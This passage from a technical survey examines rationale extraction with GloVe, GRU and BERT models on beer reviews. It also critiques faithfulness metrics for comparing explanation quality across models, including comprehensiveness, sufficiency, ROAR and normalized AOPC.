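The choice of reviews matters because people who like a beer's taste usually like its smell too. Lei and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.635 between the ratings of different aspects, so they built their subsets from reviews in which the other ratings predicted the target rating badly. In the original collection, a sentence about taste is a useful cue for the aroma label. Liu and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with a model in which a good brand makes good taste and good smell each 90% likely, a bad brand makes each 10% likely, and the label matches the smell 90% of the time. If good and bad brands are equally common, a beer that tastes good smells good with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and gets a positive aroma label with probability 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756. A generator that selects the taste sentence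 can therefore achieve fair accuracy and an F1 of zero.

Length also sets an upper limit on F1. If people highlight a share h of the words and the generator selects a smaller share s, even a perfect selection scores only

2s/(s + h).

Annotators highlighted 15.6% of the words for aroma, so a 10% rationale can reach an F1 score of at most 0.78 because it is too short to include them all. A 30% rationale can reach at most 0.68 because the surplus words lower its precision. Scores based on precision alone, such as those in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (Bastings, Aziz and Titov, 2019), don't have this limit for short rationales.

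Such differences also affect the comparison by Yuan and colleagues. They trained the GRUs themselves for 150 passes through the data, but took the BERT results from *Towards Trustworthy Explanation* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which used ten passes. Both studies used only reviews of up to 120 tokens. The scores of 32.0 and 39.5 come from training with the continuity penalty. Without it, BERT scored 27.6 with the basic method and 28.0 with the shared encoder.

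The two groups also seem to have calculated F1 differently. For the basic method with BERT, *Towards Trustworthy Explanation* reports a precision of 49.1, a recall of 28.7 and an F1 of 32.0, but the formula above gives an F1 of 36.2. For the shared encoder, the formula gives 41.7 and the paper reports 39.5. Computing F1 for each review and then averaging would produce such gaps. Yuan and colleagues' F1 for their own method follows exactly from its overall precision and recall. If they scored the GRUs in the same way, using the formula for BERT too reduces the loss from using BERT from 9.8 to 5.6 points for the basic method and from 10.7 to 8.5 for the shared encoder. The difference in calculation is too small to explain a fall from 72.3 to 14.7, so the reversal is probably real, but its size on the aroma task is uncertain.

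### Do BERT's vectors become too similar?

Yuan and colleagues attribute the poor rationales to BERT's final token vectors. Every layer mixes information between positions, and they argue that after twelve layers the vectors in a text are very similar, which they call token homogeneity. The generator applies the same small output layer to each token's vector to compute the probability of selecting that token. If the vectors for "dull" and "the" are almost equal, their selection probabilities will be too, unless the output layer has very large weights. Early in training, the generator therefore often selects uninformative words. A powerful predictor learns to guess the label from whatever words it receives, so the prediction error falls and further training does little to change the generator's selection.

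To measure similarity, Yuan and colleagues computed the trace of the covariance matrix of a text's token vectors. For vectors h₁ to hₙ with mean h̄, this equals

(1/(n − 1)) Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − h̄‖²,

so it is small when all the vectors lie close to their mean. In hotel reviews, the trace was much smaller in the last layer than in the others. This held for BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA (another pretrained transformer), each in two sizes.

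The trace also depends on the vectors' scale. Halving every vector divides the trace by four, but an output layer with doubled weights would still make the same selections. A drop in the trace at the last layer could therefore be partly due to shorter vectors. Ethayarajh's cosine similarities, which ignore length, show no general convergence within sentences in BERT's upper layers, and Brunner and colleagues could usually recover the original token from its last-layer vector. Enough information seems to remain to distinguish "dull" from "the", although a generator may not easily learn to use it during training.

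Yuan and colleagues distinguish two problems with rationales. In degeneration, the model predicts well from words only loosely related to the human highlights, such as a sentence about another aspect. In failure, it predicts correctly from words that mean almost nothing. Other papers, including Liu and colleagues' 2022 paper, use "degeneration" for the second problem.

To study degeneration, Yuan and colleagues trained a GRU and a BERT classifier on the appearance labels, matched their F1 on that task, and tested both classifiers on aroma and palate. BERT scored higher on both aspects. When they trained on aroma or palate instead, BERT again scored higher on the other two aspects. They conclude that BERT strengthens the influence of spurious correlations between aspects.

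Their printed example, a review that praises a beer's appearance but criticises its aroma and palate, suggests another reading. The BERT classifier gave the correct label for each aspect, while the GRU predicted "positive" all three times. A classifier with a single output cannot give different labels to the same input, so the test presumably used a different part of the review for each aspect. If so, BERT had learned to recognise praise and criticism of aspects it was not trained to judge. It could therefore use sentences about those aspects as cues, but the example does not prove that it relies on them when a sentence about the target aspect is present.

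For failure, they counted test reviews that met three conditions: the predicted label was correct, the rationale contained at most a share θ₁ of the highlighted words, and at least a share θ₂ of the selected tokens were punctuation, prepositions, pronouns, articles or conjunctions. Both models used the basic method and selected about 20% of the text. The rates for BERT were:

| | θ₂ = 0.3 | θ₂ = 0.4 | θ₂ = 0.5 |
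|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁ = 0.2 | 47.7% | 30.7% | 12.4% |
| θ₁ = 0.3 | 69.8% | 44.9% | 17.5% |

Yuan and colleagues report significantly lower rates for the GRU. The limits on function words are lenient, since three of the five words in "the smell of the beer" would count as meaningless. The limit on recall is more informative. A random fifth of the words would contain a fifth of the highlights on average, so BERT's selection was no better than that in nearly half the reviews.

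### Selecting words from earlier layers

Yuan and colleagues' remedy is to split one BERT into a generator, made up of the first seven layers, and a predictor, made up of the remaining five. The generator therefore makes its selection before the vectors reach the last layer. Two of its layers prune the text in stages. Each applies a small network to every token and sets the vectors of rejected tokens to zero, which stops later layers from mixing them into the remaining tokens. During training, the predictor also learns to classify the full text, and an extra loss term compares its error on the rationale with its error on the full text.

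With about 10% of the words selected from short beer reviews, the F1 scores were:

| Method, all with BERT | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic method | 25.2 | 32.0 | 29.7 |
| *Towards Trustworthy Explanation* | 39.0 | 49.1 | 38.1 |
| Early selection, without full-text training | 55.0 | 59.5 | 47.1 |
| Early selection, complete method | 56.8 | 64.0 | 50.2 |

The second row shows the best earlier method, which rewards the generator for choosing words whose removal lowers the probability of the correct label. Its F1 scores, like those of the basic method, are averaged in the apparently stricter way. The usual formula would give an F1 of 51.9 from its precision and recall for aroma, so the gain there is about 12 points instead of 15.

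The new method also outscored GRU models on the original collection. With about 20% of the words selected, it reached 89.0 for appearance, 81.9 for aroma and 55.8 for palate, while the best GRU scores were 82.6, 72.8 and 50.5. It worked about equally well with five other pretrained transformers, scoring between 87.5 and 89.3 on appearance.

These gains are consistent with the homogeneity account but do not establish it. When Yuan and colleagues varied the number of generator layers, F1 was highest with seven layers and lower with fewer or more. They attribute the drop beyond seven to the vectors becoming more similar. But each layer they added to the generator left the predictor with one fewer, so a weaker predictor could also explain the drop.

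Splitting one BERT may also weaken the guarantee that makes this design attractive, that the predictor depends only on the selected words. Yuan and colleagues write the predictor's input as the masked text, but BERT's upper layers normally take hidden vectors from the layers below, and their full-text training passes such vectors to the predictor. If the predictor also receives hidden vectors for the selected words, those vectors contain information from words that the generator later dropped. The vector at "dull" could then carry information about "heist" even when the rationale is only "never dull". The rationale would be more plausible, but the guarantee would be lost. Running the selected words through a separate BERT from the first layer would restore it.

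### A problem of training

BERT might instead do badly because the two networks are hard to train together, which is also true of GRU models. Liu and colleagues (2022) found that the basic method usually selected better words when the predictor had a lower learning rate than the generator, and did best when the predictor's rate was about a fifth of the generator's. A fast predictor adapts to the generator's poor early selections and then rewards the generator for repeating them.

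They also provoked this problem deliberately. Before joint training, they taught a GRU generator to select the first token of positive reviews and skip it in negative ones, until this signal matched the label about 75% of the time. After joint training on the palate task, the basic method had an accuracy of 87.6% and an F1 of 8.8. The shared encoder did better, with an F1 of 51.0. Meaningless rationales can therefore arise without BERT or similar token vectors.

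With BERT, small changes to the training settings have large effects. *Towards Trustworthy Explanation* reports that cutting the learning rate of the shared-encoder method from 0.00005 to 0.00001 raised F1 from 28.0 to 35.4 on aroma and from 22.4 to 31.8 on palate. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 81.7% on aroma but rose from 77.0% to 80.0% on palate. When misleading punctuation was added to the aroma training set, halving the number of training passes raised F1 from 27.0 to 39.0. All these runs used the same encoder, so its architecture alone does not determine how good the rationales are.

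A different training objective had an even larger effect. Liu and colleagues (2023) train the predictor on both the full text and the rationale, but they do not train the generator to predict the label. Instead, they train it to minimise

D(P(label | full text) ‖ P(label | rationale)),

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two predictions are identical. On the appearance task, this changed the order of the encoders:

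| Method | GRU on GloVe | ELECTRA | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic method | 72.3 | 13.7 | 14.7 |
| Shared encoder | 82.8 | 14.6 | 29.8 |
| Matching the full-text prediction | 80.1 | 85.2 | 87.1 |

The generator in the last row still consists of an encoder and a linear layer, with no early selection or pruning, so BERT's final vectors can support good selections after suitable training. This is the strongest evidence against homogeneity as a sufficient cause, although similar vectors could still make early training harder. The paper calls the obstacles to using pretrained models "mysterious" and warns that its results are very sensitive to the settings. It recommends testing new methods on small models until someone solves the problem.

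Other proposals attribute the problem to the predictor. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) suggests that large pretrained models are sensitive to very small deviations in their input, which would let them exploit accidental patterns in the generator's selections. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, show that the generator can create such patterns even in data without misleading cues. They trained a generator to select about 10% of each beer review in coherent pieces, without rewarding accuracy. A predictor trained on these selections reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full texts reached only about 58% on the same selections, so they contained little real evidence. The first predictor did not do well on new reviews, which suggests that it had largely memorised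 accidental patterns.

The proposed remedy adds an attacker, a second generator trained to select words to which the predictor assigns the wrong label. The predictor then learns to treat those words as uninformative by giving each label equal probability. With BERT and the shared encoder, this raised F1 from 26.4 to 33.6 on appearance, from 34.8 to 40.5 on aroma and from 30.9 to 33.3 on palate. On aroma, BERT still scored well below a GRU, which reached 66.9 with the same combination at a similar rationale length.

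The competing accounts predict different results for models that mix BERT and GRU components. If similar token vectors are the main problem, a BERT generator should select poor rationales even with a GRU predictor, while a GRU generator should do well with a BERT predictor. If the main problem is that the predictor exploits accidental patterns too easily, these results should be reversed. Training all four combinations on the same reviews, with the same rationale length and several learning rates and seeds for each, would distinguish the two accounts. Comparing identical GRUs on GloVe vectors and on frozen BERT vectors would come closer to isolating the effect of the embedding.

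## Faithfulness scores and whether they can be compared across models

Agreement with human highlights cannot show which words a classifier used, and planted tokens can show this only for cues that a researcher has added. On ordinary texts, the most common test of faithfulness removes the words that an explanation ranks highest and measures how the prediction changes. Comparing the resulting scores for a GloVe model and for BERT does not directly show which has the more faithful explanations, because the scores also depend on how each model combines its cues and how it responds to text with missing words.

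### Removing the rationale, or keeping nothing else

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two scores that have since become standard. Let p(x) be the probability that a classifier gives to its predicted label on the full text x, and let r be the rationale:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r),

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone).

Suppose that a classifier gives the heist review a probability of 0.90 for "positive". Two possible rationales might have these invented scores:

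| Rationale | p without it | p with it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "never dull" | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| "heist" | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.35 |

A good rationale has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. Here "never dull" scores better on both. Sufficiency is negative if the classifier is more confident given the rationale alone than given the full text.

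Attribution methods score every word, so DeYoung and colleagues take the top-scoring words as the rationale. The share of words they take matches the average share that humans highlighted in each dataset, for example 10% for film reviews. They admit that this threshold is rather ad hoc and that another threshold could give quite different results. Many later studies remove the words one after another and average the fall in probability over all the steps, a score known as the area over the perturbation curve.

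### GloVe and BERT under the same LSTM

ERASER is a collection of seven datasets with human highlights. For the first results on it, DeYoung and colleagues trained bidirectional LSTMs with an attention layer, some on GloVe vectors and some on BERT vectors. This is the closest published case to changing only the embedding, but they never used both kinds of vector on the same dataset. They used GloVe where BERT would have taken too much computing power.

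| Dataset | Vectors | Task score | Comprehensiveness, attention | Comprehensiveness, gradient | Sufficiency, attention | Sufficiency, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | GloVe | 0.428 | 0.001 | 0.009 | −0.022 | −0.079 |
| BoolQ | GloVe | 0.631 | −0.001 | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.104 |
| FEVER | GloVe | 0.660 | −0.011 | 0.070 | 0.129 | 0.077 |
| Film reviews | BERT | 0.974 | 0.091 | 0.113 | 0.035 | 0.052 |
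| MultiRC | BERT | 0.655 | 0.145 | 0.164 | 0.085 | 0.079 |
| CoS-E | BERT | 0.487 | 0.124 | 0.160 | 0.175 | 0.196 |
| e-SNLI | BERT | 0.960 | 0.115 | 0.451 | 0.622 | 0.419 |

Comprehensiveness is higher in every BERT row than in any GloVe row. But the datasets also differ greatly in length. The documents in Evidence Inference, which are reports of medical trials, average 4,761 tokens, while the sentence pairs in e-SNLI average 16. The GloVe model for Evidence Inference also performed badly, and when a classifier gives its predicted label a lower probability, that probability has less room to fall when words are removed.

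FEVER (checking claims against a text) and MultiRC (judging answers to questions about a text) allow the fairest comparison between GloVe and BERT. Both have two labels, texts of about 300 tokens and rationales that make up 20% of the text, and the two models' task scores are almost equal. With gradients, BERT did better on comprehensiveness (0.164 against 0.070 for GloVe) and practically the same on sufficiency, but these scores come from different tasks. DeYoung and colleagues also trained the models differently, fine-tuning BERT's top two layers and using a learning rate of 0.00002, against 0.01 for the GloVe models. Running the GloVe version on the short e-SNLI texts as well would have allowed a comparison on the same data.

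With GloVe embeddings, removing the words with the highest attention weights left the predictions almost unchanged on all three datasets, although those weights matched the human highlights far better than gradients did.

### Perfect explanations with unequal scores

Even on a single dataset, two models with perfect explanations can have different scores. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, demonstrate this with two linear models of four features, each equal to 1:

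f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄,

f₂ = 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄.

Both models output 1, and the coefficients explain the output exactly. Removing the features of f₁ one at a time, in order of importance, lowers the output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 after the four steps, an average of 0.75. For f₂ the falls are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. f₂ scores higher only because it relies on fewer features.

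Faithfulness scores also depend on how a model combines features. Edin and colleagues compare a model that needs either feature of a pair with one that needs both. The highest comprehensiveness any ranking can achieve is 0.6 for the first and 0.925 for the second. A review that praises a film twice resembles the first case, because either piece of praise is enough. "Never dull" resembles the second, because the phrase loses its meaning if either word is removed. Changing the embedding or encoder may alter how many cues a classifier uses and how it combines them, so raw scores could differ because of the models even if the explanations were equally faithful.

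The same thing happens in real classifiers. On one dataset, Edin and colleagues found that the highest possible score averaged 0.3 for one transformer and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first and poor for the second. The same paper lists eleven published studies that compare such scores across models. The problem also makes single results hard to interpret. In *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) tested recurrent networks and BERT on about 20,000 social-media posts and concluded that even models that classify very well do not score high on plausibility or faithfulness. Without knowing each model's highest possible score, readers can't tell whether a low faithfulness score reflects a bad explanation or a low maximum.

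Edin and colleagues propose rescaling:

normalised score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible).

Both linear models then score 1. Finding the exact limits requires trying every order of removal, and twelve words can be removed in about 479 million orders, so the limits for longer texts come from a search that keeps only the most promising orders. Rescaling changed which models ranked as most faithful. It does not remove every difference between models, because the search also runs on texts with masked words. If a model reacts oddly to masks, the search may find an order that scores well because of that reaction, and a faithful explanation would then score below 1.

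### Masking and retraining

A researcher can avoid testing a classifier on unfamiliar texts by training a new one on the masked texts. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted this idea from image recognition, where it goes by the name ROAR, for "remove and retrain". Their version, Recursive ROAR, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier and score the words of every text with an attribution method.
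2. Replace the top 10% of words in each text with a mask token.
3. Train a new classifier on the masked texts and record its performance.
4. Score the remaining words with the new classifier, mask another 10%, and continue until every word is masked.

They repeat the procedure with randomly chosen words. If the method is faithful, performance should fall faster than it does under random masking.

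Step 4 deals with redundancy. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", a classifier may use only "great", and a faithful explanation will ignore "liked". Once "great" is masked, the retrained classifier can switch to "liked" and perform as well as before, so the explanation would look wrong. Recomputing the scores lets the method find "liked" in the next round.

The faithfulness score is the area between the random curve and the method's curve, divided by the area between the random curve and the performance with all words masked. A score of zero means the method does no better than random masking. Suppose accuracy is 90% with no words masked and 50% with all of them masked, and that with half the words masked it is 80% under random masking and 60% under the method's. The two areas are then 10 and 25, so the score is 40%.

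Madsen and colleagues applied this to RoBERTa and to the LSTMs with attention that Jain and Wallace had used, on eight datasets with five seeds each. The area scores for five of the datasets, in per cent, were:

| Dataset | Attention, LSTM | Gradient, LSTM | Gradient, RoBERTa | Gradient times input, LSTM | Gradient times input, RoBERTa | Integrated gradients, LSTM | Integrated gradients, RoBERTa |
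|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 15.7 | 7.6 | 26.1 | 28.0 | 18.6 | 37.8 | 32.9 |
| Full film reviews | 29.8 | 3.1 | 25.4 | 28.4 | 16.9 | 32.5 | 35.1 |
| SNLI (inference) | 36.5 | 18.7 | 50.7 | −10.7 | 41.0 | −13.9 | 56.7 |
| Diabetes (medical notes) | 66.5 | 57.4 | 57.9 | 33.7 | 53.4 | 11.4 | 26.1 |
| bAbI-3 (artificial stories) | 77.7 | 73.0 | 34.0 | 53.9 | 22.4 | 25.9 | −27.9 |

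The ranking of the methods depends on both the model and the task. On SNLI, integrated gradients was the best method for RoBERTa and the worst for the LSTM. On bAbI-3, it did worse than random for RoBERTa. On both film datasets, the plain gradient did better than gradient times input for RoBERTa and worse for the LSTM, as in the planted-word tests. But on SNLI and the medical notes, gradient times input did better for RoBERTa. Attention ranked first for the LSTM on three of these five datasets, so it can be faithful on some tasks.

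The LSTM used GloVe vectors only on SNLI, which is also the dataset where the faithfulness scores are hardest to interpret. Madsen and colleagues masked only the first of the two sentences, and the second is informative by itself. Completely masking the first sentence reduced the LSTM's performance from 78% to 67%, a drop of only 11 points, compared with 20 for RoBERTa. Small changes in performance therefore produce large area scores, especially for the LSTM.

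The negative scores may also arise because the attribution methods explain the correct label, so the masks can reveal that label. The retrained classifier then performs better, which makes the method look less faithful than it is. Madsen and colleagues saw signs of this in the LSTM on SNLI when they ran the older, non-recursive version of the test. A score of −13.9 for integrated gradients is therefore weak evidence that it picks worse words than chance would.

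On the medical notes, the two models received different text, since the notes average more than 2,200 tokens and RoBERTa was given only 512. Recursive ROAR trains new classifiers in every round, so it evaluates an explanation method on a type of model and a task. It cannot show whether the explanations of one particular trained classifier are faithful.

### How classifiers react to masks

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency do test the classifier of interest, but, like LIME, they test it on unfamiliar texts. The score may then depend as much on how the classifier reacts to masks as on the explanation. *Robust Infidelity* (Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz, 2023) gives an example from a film-review classifier. The classifier gives "The beautiful images and solemn words" a 99.1% probability of being positive. Masking "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowers this to 71.7%, but masking "The" and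 "and" as well, which leaves only "words", raises it to 94.8%. The label stayed positive throughout, even though the explanation ranked sensible words first.

To test how this affects comparisons between models, Crothers and colleagues used integrated gradients to rank tokens for BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on four datasets, then masked the tokens in that order until the predicted label changed. Their fidelity score is 100% minus the average percentage of tokens they had to mask. A text whose label never changes scores zero.

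| Dataset | F1, BERT | F1, RoBERTa | Fidelity, BERT | Fidelity, RoBERTa | Label never changed, BERT | Label never changed, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 91.0 | 92.0 | 49.1 | 45.5 | 35.0% | 35.5% |
| Wikipedia comments | 90.3 | 90.7 | 30.4 | 11.8 | 9.0% | 86.0% |
| Civil Comments | 83.6 | 83.0 | 10.3 | 5.0 | 88.0% | 94.0% |
| Climate tweets | 65.0 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 72.2 | 5.5% | 14.0% |

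On Wikipedia comments, which the models label toxic or harmless, BERT's fidelity is more than twice RoBERTa's (30.4 against 11.8) at nearly the same F1. The order reverses if only the texts whose label changed are counted. The other texts contribute zero to the score, so dividing by the share of texts whose label changed gives an average of 30.4/0.91 ≈ 33 for BERT and 11.8/0.14 ≈ 84 for RoBERTa. In those texts, RoBERTa's label changed after about 16% of the tokens on average, and BERT's after about 67%.

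Most of these comments are harmless, and masking words in a harmless comment gives no reason to call it toxic. The figures would fit a BERT classifier that labels almost any heavily masked comment toxic and a RoBERTa classifier that labels most such comments harmless. RoBERTa gets the lower score even though its behaviour is more sensible.

Crothers and colleagues also found that masking the Wikipedia comments moved BERT's internal vectors further from those of ordinary texts than it moved RoBERTa's. They advise using such scores to compare explanations of the same model, not to compare different models. They did not test static embeddings, but if masking can affect two transformers of nearly the same design this differently, its effect on an LSTM with GloVe vectors may well differ from both.

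### Training on masked texts

One response is to include masked texts in the classifier's training. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) changed only the fine-tuning of RoBERTa. They left half the texts in each training batch intact. For each of the others, they picked a random masking rate between 0% and 100% and masked that share of the tokens. They could then run the erasure test on the resulting classifier without retraining it.

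On 16 datasets, this did not reduce performance on ordinary texts. When every token was masked, the new models did about as well as always guessing the most common label, whereas normally fine-tuned models often did worse. In a statistical test of the new models' hidden vectors, masked texts also generally fell within the range of their training data.

The study repeats the recursive masking and reports the same kind of area score. These are the results for film-review sentences, in per cent:

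| Method | Masked fine-tuning | Recursive ROAR |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 40.4 | 26.1 |
| Gradient times input, absolute | 23.5 | 18.6 |
| Gradient times input, signed | −12.2 | not tested |
| Integrated gradients, absolute | 45.3 | 32.9 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 105.6 | not tested |
| Leaving out one word, absolute | 54.9 | not tested |
| Leaving out one word, signed | 171.3 | not tested |

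Scores can exceed 100% because a signed method removes only the words that support the label. This can push the classifier towards the wrong label and make it perform worse than it would with no words at all. Signed and absolute versions therefore need separate comparisons.

Gradient times input did worse than random when the signs of its scores were kept and better than random when they were dropped. This supports what the planted-word tests on BERT suggested, that the method often gives important words in a transformer a large score with the wrong sign. Leaving out one word at a time did best among the methods in the table, but some of that success comes from computing its scores by masking words, much as the test does.

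Masked fine-tuning answers the objection for classifiers trained in this way. But it produces a different classifier, so it cannot be used to measure how faithful a normally trained classifier's explanations are. Madsen and colleagues (2024) could not compare the faithfulness of the two, because masked texts would again be unfamiliar to the normally trained one. They also tested only masked language models. An LSTM on GloVe vectors could be trained on randomly masked texts too, so that both models in a comparison would have had the same training on masks.

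### Comparing explanations with random ones

The other reply leaves the classifier as it is and asks whether an explanation does better than random words of the same number. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, keep the top 20% of tokens and compute how much of the prediction survives:

retention = (p(rationale kept) − p(empty text)) / (p(full text) − p(empty text)).

They do the same for 50 random sets of tokens. The win rate is the share of these sets that the explanation beats. They also vary how they remove the other tokens, either deleting them or replacing them with tokens from other texts. In their example, a review calls a film "gorgeous", "witty" and "seductive", and the explanation picks "gorgeous" and "seductive". Switching from deletion to replacement lowers the explanation's retention from 0.79 to 0.39 and its win rate from 92% to 68%.

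Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradients on seven language models, from GPT-2 to models with eight billion parameters, and four English datasets. For attention in Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, the win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. For Qwen 2.5 on the same data, the two rates were 77.3% and 77.5%. In 5 of 28 attention comparisons, the choice between deletion and replacement determined whether the win rate passed 55%, their threshold for positive evidence.

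With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and method had win rates below 50%, and 14 of these used gradient-based methods. Basu and Chakraborty describe all 18 as worse than random, which is too strong. Six lie within three percentage points of 50%, and ties count as losses, so even a random explanation could score slightly below 50%.

Their main results include no BERT classifier, but an appendix tests four methods on BERT with five datasets. On full film reviews, gradients beat random words significantly in 57.4% of texts, and attention did so in 33.2%. On film-review sentences, LIME did so in 11.4%. Every other combination scored 0%. With 100 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101. If the correction for multiple tests covered all 500 texts of a dataset at the stated level of 0.10, at least 50 texts would have to reach that minimum before any counted as significant.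 A score of 0% may therefore mean that fewer than 10% of texts reached the minimum.

The random baseline matters most when any removal changes the model's output. Basu and Chakraborty also removed steps from the written reasoning of large language models. In one case comprehensiveness was 0.95, although the chosen steps scored higher than random ones only 19% of the time. The raw score was high because removing almost any steps changed the answer.

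Zhao and Aletras (2024) found in *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* that a baseline does not settle comparisons between models. They rescaled each score by the model's output on an empty input and divided it by the score of random words. Averaged over three French tasks and five attribution methods, comprehensiveness was 1.51 for a French RoBERTa and 1.06 for the multilingual XLM-R. With BERT, the multilingual model scored higher, at 1.26 compared with 1.06 for the French one. When they perturbed each token in proportion to its importance instead of removing it, the French RoBERTa and XLM-R were practically equal, at 1.10 each.

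They suggest that tokenizers cause much of the gap, since it was larger where the multilingual model split words into more pieces. Switching from GloVe to BERT also changes the tokenizer, so the same effect could appear there. The softer test may also hide real differences. Several of its scores were close to 1 for both models, so it hardly separated the attribution methods from random words.

### Which comparisons are sound

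These scores are most safely used to compare explanation methods on one trained model. Every method then has the same highest possible score and is tested on the same classifier, whose response to masked words affects the result. The ranking of the methods should still hold under more than one way of removing words, because a method can score well by choosing words whose removal happens to disrupt the model's predictions.

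Raw scores from different models are not comparable. Subtracting a random baseline helps, but the answer can depend on what else one takes into account, as these invented figures illustrate:

| | GloVe model | BERT model |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness of the explanation | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Comprehensiveness of random words | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Highest possible comprehensiveness | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Gain over random words | 0.08 | 0.13 |
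| Gain as a share of the possible gain | 0.44 | 0.26 |

The GloVe model has the higher raw score, BERT has the larger gain over random words, and the GloVe model leads again when the gain is divided by the largest possible gain. A positive gain in each model is good evidence that a method finds words relevant to that model. A method can be called more faithful on one model than on the other only if the models come in the same order in both of the last two rows. That order must hold under several removal operations and several seeds, with whole words removed from the same texts. None of the above comparisons between recurrent networks and transformers meets that standard.

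One can test whether two classifiers rely on different words without comparing scores across models. The test takes reviews that both classifiers label positive, removes the GloVe model's top words from BERT's input, and compares the fall in BERT's probability with the fall after removing BERT's own top words. If the falls are 0.12 and 0.30, BERT depends more on its own list than on the GloVe model's. Both falls come from the same classifier on the same reviews, so they have the same maximum. The test should also be run on the GloVe model, using BERT's top words. Repeating it with the top words of a second BERT, trained with another seed, would show how large a gap a change of seed alone produces.
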